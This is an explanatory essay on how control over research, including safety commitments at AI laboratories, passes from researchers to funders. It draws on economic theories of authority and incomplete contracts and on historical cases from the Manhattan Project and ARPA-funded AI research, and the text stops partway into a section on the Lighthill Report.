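# How control over AI research passes from researchers to funders

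## What it means to control research, and how money moves that control

Control over research is the power to decide what a project's members study, how much money and computing power they get, what they publish, and who may use the results. The scientists who start a project usually make most of these decisions themselves. As the work grows, they need outside money, and the funder who supplies it (an investor, a parent company, a donor, a government agency, a large customer) tends to gain some of that power in return. Several AI laboratories started out with safety commitments, which are promises to prevent harm by limiting, delaying or forgoing research, release or use. A funder who gains control of such a laboratory also gains a say in whether it keeps those promises.

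In January 1978, the drug-delivery company ALZA gave the Swiss pharmaceutical company Ciba-Geigy formal control of its research in exchange for funding. ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) describes the terms. Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, a dominant vote on the joint board that approved research projects, and 80% of the shareholder votes, on stock that would convert into 53% of the equity. ALZA's scientists still went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions outright, and in November 1981 the frustrated funder agreed to sell its stake back.

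### Seven decisions that can change hands

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given question. Seven decision rights matter most in an AI laboratory, and different safety commitments depend on each.

| Decision right | Question it settles | A safety commitment that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | What do researchers study, and what do they leave alone? | Refusing a dangerous line of work |
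| Budget and computing power | Who gets money and machine time? | Reserving machine time for safety tests |
| Publication | Which findings go out, and when? | Withholding a hazardous method, or reporting a failed test |
| Release | When does a model reach users? | Waiting until the tests are complete |
| Permitted uses | Who may use the model, and for what? | Turning down weapons or surveillance work |
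| Hiring | Who joins, who leads, who has to go? | Protecting staff who object |
| Sale of the organisation | Who may buy it or rewrite its charter? | Holding a buyer to earlier promises |

Funders rarely take all of these together. Lerner and Merges counted 25 distinct control rights in contracts between biotechnology companies and their funders, and only ten of the 300 possible pairs regularly appeared together.

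Inside a large company, control over research can move without a new contract. In 2025 Meta added a review that research from its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had to pass before publication, as Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, began reporting to Alexandr Wang, who according to SiliconANGLE (2025) had joined that year after Meta invested $14 billion in his data-labelling company. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that commercial AI teams had taken priority over FAIR's long-term research. Meta had always held the rights to make these decisions, but for years it had left many of them to the researchers.

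### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. They argue that someone can have formal authority without real authority because they lack information. A funder with formal authority can always overrule a researcher, but a funder who cannot tell good projects from bad ones will approve what the researcher proposes, for fear of picking something worse.

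In their model the two sides first agree who holds formal authority. Each then spends effort finding out what the candidate projects are worth; the funder succeeds with probability E and the researcher with probability e. Whoever lacks formal authority makes a recommendation, and whoever holds it chooses. Suppose the funder holds it. With probability E the funder knows the options and picks its own favourite. With probability 1 − E it does not, and then an informed researcher's proposal goes through. So the researcher in effect decides with probability

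(1 − E)e

and nothing starts at all if both sides stay ignorant.

In a young project with a distracted funder, E might be 0.2 and e might be 0.6. The researcher then decides 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time and the funder 20%, and the other 32% of the time there is no project. If the field becomes valuable, the funder works harder to understand it, because being right is worth more, and the researcher works less hard to find projects, because the funder is more likely to overrule the researcher's choice. If E rises to 0.7 and e falls to 0.4, the researcher decides 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time, even though no contract has changed. Most of the drop comes from the funder's increased attention, since the researcher's share would have fallen to 18% even if e had stayed at 0.6.

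The numbers are only illustrative, but their direction follows from the two conditions that fix each side's effort in the model:

(1 − αe)B = g′<sub>P</sub>(E) and (1 − E)b = g′<sub>A</sub>(e)

Here B is the funder's profit from its favourite project, α is the fraction of that profit it can expect from the researcher's favourite, and b is the researcher's personal benefit from having their favourite chosen. The right-hand sides are the marginal costs of effort for the funder and the researcher. A higher B raises the funder's effort, E, which in turn lowers the researcher's effort, e. The funder also looks harder when α is low, meaning that the two sides want different things. A safety commitment that has started to cost the funder money lowers α.

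If the researcher held the formal right to decide, nobody could overrule an informed researcher, so the researcher would decide with probability e instead of (1 − E)e. The difference is Ee, the chance that both sides know enough to disagree. With effort held fixed, that is 12% in the early case and 28% in the later one. Researchers who sign away formal authority at the start therefore give up little control at first but more later.

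Researchers can keep real authority for a long time under a funder with full formal rights. Aghion and Tirole describe how this can happen when a funder oversees too many projects to study each one, when a decision is urgent, when several owners share the profit and each leaves the checking to the others, or when a funder wants a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Researchers control none of these conditions. An overloaded funder can hire staff, and a matter that was once unimportant to it can become its main source of income.

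### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Contracts can assign formal authority, but no contract covers everything that may happen over ten years. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore based a theory of ownership on this limitation. In their theory, the owner of an asset holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains the idea with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. Their contract fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, the plant turns out to need coal low in ash, but nobody had thought to include ash in the definition of quality. The mine's owner can charge heavily for the switch because the plant has no other mine nearby. If the plant had bought the mine at the outset, it could have ordered the manager to dig the cleaner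 coal and replaced a manager who refused. But the manager would then have had less reason to come up with improvements, because each one would need the owner's permission and the owner would be expected to take part of the gain.

A laboratory that builds its work around one funder's computers is in much the same position as the plant. It can contract for a fixed amount of machine time, but it cannot foresee how much a model three generations later will need, and the owner of the machines decides what happens then. Safety commitments are incomplete in the same way. A promise to test models "adequately" before release does not define what is adequate, so whoever holds the residual control rights decides, unless other terms settle it.

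Hart notes an exception that is important for research. Buying the mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, since the manager can bargain as hard from inside the company as from outside. Something like this may explain ALZA after 1978. Being indispensable also makes the threat to leave a researcher's best source of real authority, though the threat mostly works only until it is carried out. LeCun told Meta's staff in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025), but FAIR stayed with Meta.

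The ownership theory has some experimental support. In *The Management of Innovation* (2017), 576 participants played research units and customers. Both sides could invest in making an innovation, and they then bargained over the revenue. Ownership affected both the investments and the split, as the theory predicts. Communication between the players eased a problem theorists had expected, that a customer would refuse to give up ownership to a research unit with no cash.

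### When the money runs short

That missing cash is the starting point for Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*. Their entrepreneur has no wealth and cares about more than money; pursuing a vision for the company is one of Hart's examples. Their investor is rich and cares about nothing else. If the entrepreneur keeps all the control, the investor may never see a return and so may not invest. If the investor takes all of it, the vision goes whenever it gets in the way of profit, and the entrepreneur cannot afford to buy it back. Under some assumptions the best contract makes control depend on events: the entrepreneur keeps it while results are good and the investor takes over when they disappoint. (A published comment under the same title, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the result needs an additional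 condition.)

Real contracts often have this shape. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, found that voting and board control in venture capital deals frequently depended on financial results. An investor might gain control of the board if earnings fell below a set level, and give up most of its control rights if the company did very well. A costly safety commitment plays the same role as the vision in Aghion and Bolton's model, because the people who made the commitment value it for its own sake, while an investor interested only in returns does not.

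Being short of money also weakens researchers' bargaining position when they sign a contract. Merges and Lerner (1997) examined 200 contracts in *The Control of Strategic Alliances*, the working-paper version of the biotechnology study, and found that the smaller company kept more control rights when its finances were healthier. In 1991, managers at ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a pharmaceutical partner would drag out negotiations until the company's cash was nearly gone. So they listed the company's shares in May, negotiated afterwards, and in December won an equal role in planning American marketing, among other rights.

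Success and shortage therefore both shift control to funders. When results become more valuable, the funder has more at stake and gets involved in decisions it used to approve without scrutiny. Researchers who run short of money have to sign rights away to get more. A laboratory with very valuable results and computing bills that exceed its income faces both pressures at once.

### When researchers should keep the agenda

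Funders may still have good reason to direct some research. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, ask when it is efficient for scientists to choose their own projects. Scientists like that freedom and accept lower pay for it, roughly 20–30% lower according to evidence from biologists with several job offers. The drawback is that they may pursue questions that don't lead to a product.

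Suppose a drug needs ten successful stages of research and will then be worth $10 billion. At the last stage wages hardly matter, and an owner wants every scientist on the task. At the first stage, if there is one chance in a thousand that the other nine will succeed, success is worth only about $10 million. Paying each scientist $100,000 a year instead of $200,000 may then be worth more than the power to give orders. In the simplest version of the model a firm should take over once

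pV > z

where p is the chance of completing the current stage, V the value of completing it, and z the compensation a scientist would want for doing work they dislike. V rises with every stage that succeeds, so the efficient handover runs from scientists to firm and never back.

Firms can take over research too early. In one worked example with eight stages, research has a 7.8% chance of ending in a product if academic scientists run the first three stages, but only a 4.4% chance if a firm takes over after the first. The chance falls because the firm, at private-sector wages, hires too few people for the early work. A firm also has trouble credibly promising to leave scientists alone, since the gain from supervising them grows as the product gets closer. Aghion and colleagues suggest that nonprofit status makes such a promise believable, because a university administrator with no share in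 the profits has little reason to interfere.

This calculation has two limits as a guide to AI laboratories. First, actual bargains do not follow the efficient schedule. Lerner and Merges found that funders got *more* control rights in early-stage projects, perhaps because companies at that stage also tend to be poor. Second, and more seriously, the calculation includes only the value of the product and the scientists' wages, and leaves out harm to outsiders. It therefore cannot justify letting a funder decide whether a model is safe to release, even though there may well be an efficient time to give the funder control of the research agenda.

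### Dilution, and the legal forms meant to resist it

Selling shares transfers formal authority from founders to investors. Suppose the founders own the whole company and each funding round leaves new investors with 25% of it. The founders hold 75% after one round, 0.75² = 56% after two and 0.75³ = 42% after three. At one vote per share, they lose their majority in the third round. They may lose control sooner, because investors can bargain for board seats and vetoes separately from their shareholding.

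A special share belongs to a class of stock that carries control rights out of proportion to its economic value. If every founder's share carries ten votes, founders with 42% of the stock still cast 88% of the votes, and they keep a majority through eight such rounds. Other special shares carry the right to elect particular directors. Investors can hold special shares too. Ciba-Geigy's 80% of the votes in ALZA came from a special class of stock.

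Other legal forms change whom the people in charge must serve. Fiduciary duty is the legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf, and directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This legally allows them to keep an expensive safety commitment but does not oblige them to put it first. A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company, usually by appointing its directors. The charity's board owes its duty to the charitable purpose. In a trust, trustees hold shares or powers and must use them for the people or purpose named in the founding document. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its directors.

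The theory that supports using disinterested overseers also implies that they have a weakness. Someone with no share in the profits has little reason to interfere but also little reason to become informed, and in Aghion and Tirole's model the uninformed party approves whatever subordinates propose. A right to information helps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which the executives who decide to deploy a model must share that decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The trust also receives reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. Advance notice still gives an overseer much less control than a right to stop the deployment would.

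### Three tests for a safeguard

A funder can readily agree to a safeguard that never works against its interests, so the existence of a trust or charter clause is weak evidence of who controls the research. What later happened to the trust or clause is better evidence.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes making AI laboratories show who can stop them. It points out that a contract binds least when it matters most. A laboratory that faces a stop on years of work can withdraw from the contract, restructure itself, or move the work somewhere the contract does not reach. Judging whether control survived the transfer therefore means checking who could amend the charter, dissolve the trust or dismiss the overseers, and whether they did so when new money came in.

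It seems fairest to treat a power to stop as unproven if nobody has used or tested it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a power "a claim, not a fact", though three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose. An unused veto can still work by deterrence. Aghion and Tirole make a related point about measuring real authority, which is that a count of overrulings misses the projects people never proposed because they knew they would be refused. Bank supervisors likewise send many letters for every licence they withdraw. But Credit Suisse's supervisor, which had broad powers, voiced concerns about the bank for years without ever using its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A drill under independent observation could remove some of the doubt about an unused safeguard.

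One test of a safeguard is whether it changed a decision against the funder's wishes, but few safeguards will have clear evidence on this. If a board delays a release that the investors also wanted to delay, the delay is no evidence of the board's power over them. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of outright stops. Interpreting that number also requires a record of what the funder wanted beforehand and some idea of what it lost by giving way. Where no such record exists, they judge an overseer's independence more bluntly, by asking who can fire the overseer and who pays the overseer's pension.

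## The atomic bomb project: from physicists to the Army and the Atomic Energy Commission, 1939–1954

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. It grew out of experiments that a few physicists, several of them refugees from fascism, began in 1939 with borrowed money. They then pressed the government to support the work. In 1945, seventy people at one of the project's laboratories petitioned the president about the bomb's use, but he never saw the petition.

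### Secrecy by agreement

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In this reaction, a neutron breaks up an atomic nucleus, which releases more neutrons that break up other nuclei. Szilard feared the consequences, so he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. As Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret*, a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict the use of his work.

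In January 1939 Szilard learned in New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, a process called fission. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing about fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" and called a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it is the chance of dying, as Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*.

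Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and in March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. They had no funder to consult, so the physicists could decide for themselves whether to publish. Szilard's circle proposed that laboratories still send papers to journals, which would establish who had discovered what, but ask the editors to delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to go along with a majority. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington also agreed.

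Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. Weart adds that the French might have had trouble raising money for nuclear power if others published first. In April the team published an estimate of the neutrons released per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The Columbia group gave up and published too.

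A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940, after the war had persuaded many doubters. Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, abandoned carbon, and never obtained enough of the heavy water they chose instead. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American laboratories published on fission. The government took no part, and an admiral had told Szilard that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

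### From the government's blessing to its money

Szilard had meanwhile drafted the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein signed and addressed to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. Szilard and his friends wanted only the government's "blessing", which they hoped would help them raise money from foundations. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and at its first meeting an Army representative asked how much they needed. Szilard mentioned $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. The representative explained at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, suggested that perhaps someone should review the Army's budget, and the physicists got the money.

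Months passed without a payment. Szilard still controlled his own publications, and he got the committee to meet again by threatening to publish a paper on how to build a reactor. But in June 1940 the chairman assembled the physicists as an advisory group and told them he would dissolve it after the meeting. His concern was that if the government spent half a million dollars and the idea failed, Congress might ask why officials had relied on recent immigrants. Szilard lost his advisory seat before the larger sums arrived. That November, he joined Columbia's payroll under a $40,000 government contract.

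In October 1941 Roosevelt restricted decisions on atomic policy to himself and five others. Two of them, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, administered wartime science, but none of the six was doing the uranium research. Bush then recommended bringing in the Army, because the project needed factories that no university could build. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and by the end of the war the government had spent about $2 billion on the project.

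### How the Army gained the other decision rights

Groves relied on compartmentalisation, the rule that people learn only what their own job requires. In Aghion and Tirole's model, researchers keep real authority by knowing more than the funder. Under Groves's rule, the funder saw the whole project, while a chemist in Chicago knew too little to judge the research agenda beyond the next task. The Army also took over from Breit's volunteers the choice of which colleagues could read a sensitive paper. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, won an exception for discussions inside its fence.

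Szilard had first used patents to control how others used his idea. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, stated that everyone on the project had to assign "their entire rights to any inventions" to the government (quoted in Picker, 2014). Officials worried that scientists who owned patents might try to control how others used the inventions (WVIA, 2008). Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* describes a secret attempt to acquire a monopoly on the patent rights. Szilard and Fermi were left to argue about payment, and Turchetti's *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (2006) follows Fermi's case to 1953.

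Scientists could bargain over their terms of employment only at the start. Groves planned to make the Los Alamos scientists Army officers, who would have had to obey orders. Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and Bacher wrote in his acceptance letter that it would also serve as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military. The Army dropped the plan because it needed scientists like them. Leaving later had much less effect. The work continued when Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb.

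Security clearance, the permission to see secret information, gave the Army the final say over who could work on the project. Groves kept Szilard under surveillance, though Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, found him useful. On 31 May 1945 senior officials agreed to remove "undesirable scientists", but not until after the bomb had been tested or used, according to meeting notes reproduced in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005).

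### The Franck Report and the petition

Many of the physicists had joined to keep Germany from getting the bomb first. No contract covered what would happen if Germany lost. In Hart's terms, the government held the residual control rights, so after Germany surrendered in May 1945, it decided what the bomb was for.

Stimson had set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators, to advise on the bomb. Its Scientific Panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. By 1 June the committee had concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton briefed his Chicago staff only afterward, so they raised their objections after the committee had decided.

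Seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, replied on 11 June with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They asked for a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They would have allowed use against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. Even if control was impossible, they thought the United States should delay using the bomb, because secrecy would lengthen its lead. They wanted "the highest political leadership" to weigh the question and did not claim authority over national policy.

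Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with doubts of his own. On 16 June the Scientific Panel gave the opposite advice to the report's. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists were divided, but concluded that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that, as scientists, they had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in the political problems it raised. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June. It also recommended telling Stalin about the project, which was close to one of the Panel's proposals, but at Potsdam Truman mentioned only a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

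Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. An early July version of his petition drew 59 signatures, and he rewrote it to widen its support. In the fairly moderate final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, he asked the president to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. The 70 signers, Szilard included, ranged from Wigner and the director of the biology division to research assistants, a technician and soldiers with scientific training.

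Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy. Nichols passed it to Groves, who held it until August, and an assistant to Stimson filed it as secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven.

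Compton also had the laboratory polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes.

| What the scientists could choose | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
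| Demonstrate the weapon publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Opponents of immediate full use could cite the 83% who wanted a demonstration first, while supporters of military use could cite the 61% who chose an option that involved using the weapon in Japan. The most popular option, a "military demonstration", was also the vaguest, since it might have meant an attack on a remote base or on a city.

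### The scientists change a law

After the war, the War Department wanted a permanent law on atomic energy, and in October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced its bill. The bill would have given oversight to part-time commissioners, allowed serving military officers to run the work day to day, and imposed long prison terms on scientists who broke security rules. May's committee closed its hearings after one day.

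Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill. Many younger scientists were appalled, and Herbert Anderson, who had worked with Fermi since 1939, wrote that his confidence in the project's scientific leaders was shaken. Scientists at the project's sites formed associations, sent members to Washington and explained the physics to congressmen and reporters. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts their argument that there was "no secret to be kept". May had to reopen his hearings, Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December.

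The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put five full-time civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists had changed who held formal authority, but they got much less of what they wanted on secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had alarmed Congress, which gave the armed forces a liaison committee and treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment someone produced it. Congress also barred patents on atomic weapons and required the FBI to investigate people before they could see secret data. The law gave the government control over publication, which physicists had exercised themselves in 1940.

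### The hydrogen bomb advice

The Act also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to advise the commissioners on scientific and technical matters. Oppenheimer chaired it. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. The commissioners then asked the committee whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could destroy 100 square miles or more.

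The eight members who met in October all opposed a crash programme, but for different reasons. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, recommended never building the weapon. They believed that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet Super. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made American restraint conditional on other countries pledging to forgo it too. They also wanted the president to tell the public that starting the work would be wrong. Glenn Seaborg, the absent ninth member, had written that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

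The commissioners split three to two against the programme and told Truman that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The military chiefs, Lawrence, the physicist Edward Teller and McMahon, whose bill had created the Commission, all wanted the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes and ordered the work to proceed. Fermi spent part of that summer at Los Alamos helping with the calculations.

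Herbert York, who had directed a laboratory founded to speed up the hydrogen bomb, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice was basically correct. The United States tested its first large hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested one of similar design, so it probably could have waited. But Soviet scientists had started their own work before Truman's decision, and American restraint might not have stopped them.

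### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

In December 1953 Nichols, by then the Commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. The charges covered his prewar Communist associations, a false story he had told security officers in 1943, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing the following spring, the Commission's lawyer questioned him closely on the 1949 report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed an exchange in which Oppenheimer conceded he had signed a statement opposing the hydrogen bomb itself as well as a crash programme to build it. The lawyer also challenged his claim that the committee had been unanimous.

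The hearing board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. They wrote that they had based their decision on his character and associations, not his advice, and he had admitted that he lied in 1943. But they could have stopped consulting him by letting the contract run out. Any adviser could see that an unwelcome recommendation might become evidence in a loyalty case. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

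### What an advisory seat was worth, and who should have decided

An advisory seat gave scientists secret information and a hearing before officials, but little power over decisions the officials cared about. The Scientific Panel's main recommendation in 1945 matched what the Interim Committee already wanted, so it doesn't show that the panel had influence. The General Advisory Committee opposed what the military wanted and delayed it by about three months. Secrecy also prevented both groups from taking their case to the public.

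Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from failures like these that people who want reliable influence must make the decisions themselves. Langosco (2022), reviewing their study, accepted only the weaker lesson that such people need to understand the institutions they work with. The campaign of 1945–46 supports the weaker lesson. The scientists had no vote in Congress, but they could speak publicly, legislators wanted their expertise, and the law was still undecided, conditions that rarely held inside the project.

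There is a strong case that elected governments should have made these decisions anyway. No one had elected the physicists, and they disagreed so much that letting the scientists decide would have meant choosing which scientists. Voters bore the burden of the war and could remove a president. The dissenters of 1945 largely accepted this, asking political leaders to consider their arguments rather than demanding a veto. People make the same case for elected control in disputes over military contracts for AI.

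Truman had less control over the bomb in 1945 than his formal authority suggests. Until 10 August, Groves and Stimson held much of the real authority. Truman's first full briefing on the bomb lasted no more than 45 minutes, as Wellerstein shows in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, and Truman complained about having to read the papers. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein believes, unlike most scholars, that Truman sincerely misunderstood the plan. On 10 August, after the bombs had destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to atomic bombing, and the Army's chief of staff required Truman's express permission for another attack.

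The case for elected control is therefore a poor defence of the officials who kept the petition from the president. It better supports the hydrogen bomb decision, because Truman knew in 1950 that his scientific advisers opposed the weapon, and he had the authority to overrule them.

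## Public agencies as funders: AI under ARPA and gene-splicing safety rules under the NIH, 1962–1993

The American military also paid for most early research on artificial intelligence, through the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds risky technology. At first the military gave these researchers much more freedom than it had given the physicists on the bomb project, but from about 1970 ARPA took back much of the control it had left to them. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to splice genes wrote safety rules for their own work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, then made those rules a condition of its grants.

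### Broad grants from an insider

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI as a field. Funding grew larger from 1962, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), when ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office, first headed by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Over the next few years the office concentrated its AI money on MIT, Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and the separate Stanford Research Institute (SRI). At MIT, a computing programme called Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

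The office had a tiny staff, often approved proposals within weeks, and renewed the funding of its favoured university centres every three years. Allen Newell, who led AI research at Carnegie, recalled that once a grant arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". Roland and Shiman (2002) quote him in *Strategic Computing*, a history the agency commissioned. The agency argued for months with the historians' university about who would control the findings, and withdrew its funding before the historians had finished.

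ARPA always had the formal authority to end a grant, and Licklider, who had worked at MIT, knew the field well enough to use it. He left decisions to the researchers because he wanted nearly the same things they did and was sure military uses would follow. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α was close to 1, so ARPA had little to gain from checking the researchers' choices.

Only a small circle had this freedom. Licklider worked with a former MIT colleague on the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman found little sign that anyone at the time accused him of impropriety, and the office's early record in computer graphics and networking was outstanding. But the researchers' freedom depended on the outlook of whoever ran the office, and they had no contract to protect it if the director changed.

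### Congress asks for military relevance

Lawrence Roberts took over the office in 1969 and gave AI a formal programme with its own line in the budget. That made it easier for the Pentagon and Congress to ask what they were getting for the money. In November 1969, with the Vietnam War going badly, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research with a direct and apparent military use. Its sponsor, Senator Mike Mansfield, thought civilian agencies should fund the rest. Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the department kept the procedures it had adopted to comply. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

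At first the office mostly changed how it described the work. Roberts recalled that his staff's submissions to Congress emphasised the possible impact of AI and played down the theory. George Heilmeier, an engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, went much further. He wanted to know what was new about each proposal, how anyone would measure its success, and what its milestones were. AI researchers told him their work was too complicated to explain to non-experts, so he studied the material himself. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". DARPA's formal authority had not changed, but its director now disagreed with the researchers and knew enough to overrule them.

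At the start of the 1970s, the office spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied. Under Heilmeier, those proportions roughly reversed. Licklider, who was running the office for a second time, left under pressure from Heilmeier, and an Army colonel with a physics doctorate replaced him. Stanford had to restructure one proposal completely to include milestones, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. Les Earnest of Stanford's AI laboratory objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries".

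According to the National Research Council, DARPA's funding of MIT, Carnegie and Stanford did not fall much. The wider field did not shrink either. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, shows that the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The few people who had received large grants through informal agreements lost the most. They also wrote many of the memoirs, which may be why the decade has a reputation as a disaster for AI.

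### A speech programme without an agreed test

In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could follow continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended aiming for only 1,000 words, a few speakers, a single narrow subject and no background noise. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to fund another five.

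Five years later, Carnegie and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated their systems. SRI had built one with a partner, but nobody ever tested it. Carnegie's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the outset, and some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency ended it without funding the second five years. Licklider concluded that the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it".

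As with the coal contract that omitted ash, the researchers and the agency had agreed on a goal but not on how to measure it, and when they disagreed, the agency decided. When DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance. Annual tests spread the best techniques quickly, though critics thought they narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried. DARPA had probably judged the cancelled programme too early, since a leading commercial dictation program of the 1990s descended from work at Carnegie that the programme had funded.

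### The Lighthill Report

British researchers lost much more. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, had helped establish Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, headed by Donald Michie. By the early 1970s the council doubted that AI was delivering what its supporters had promised, while Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers. The council commissioned a report from Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no background in AI. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described his report as the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers.

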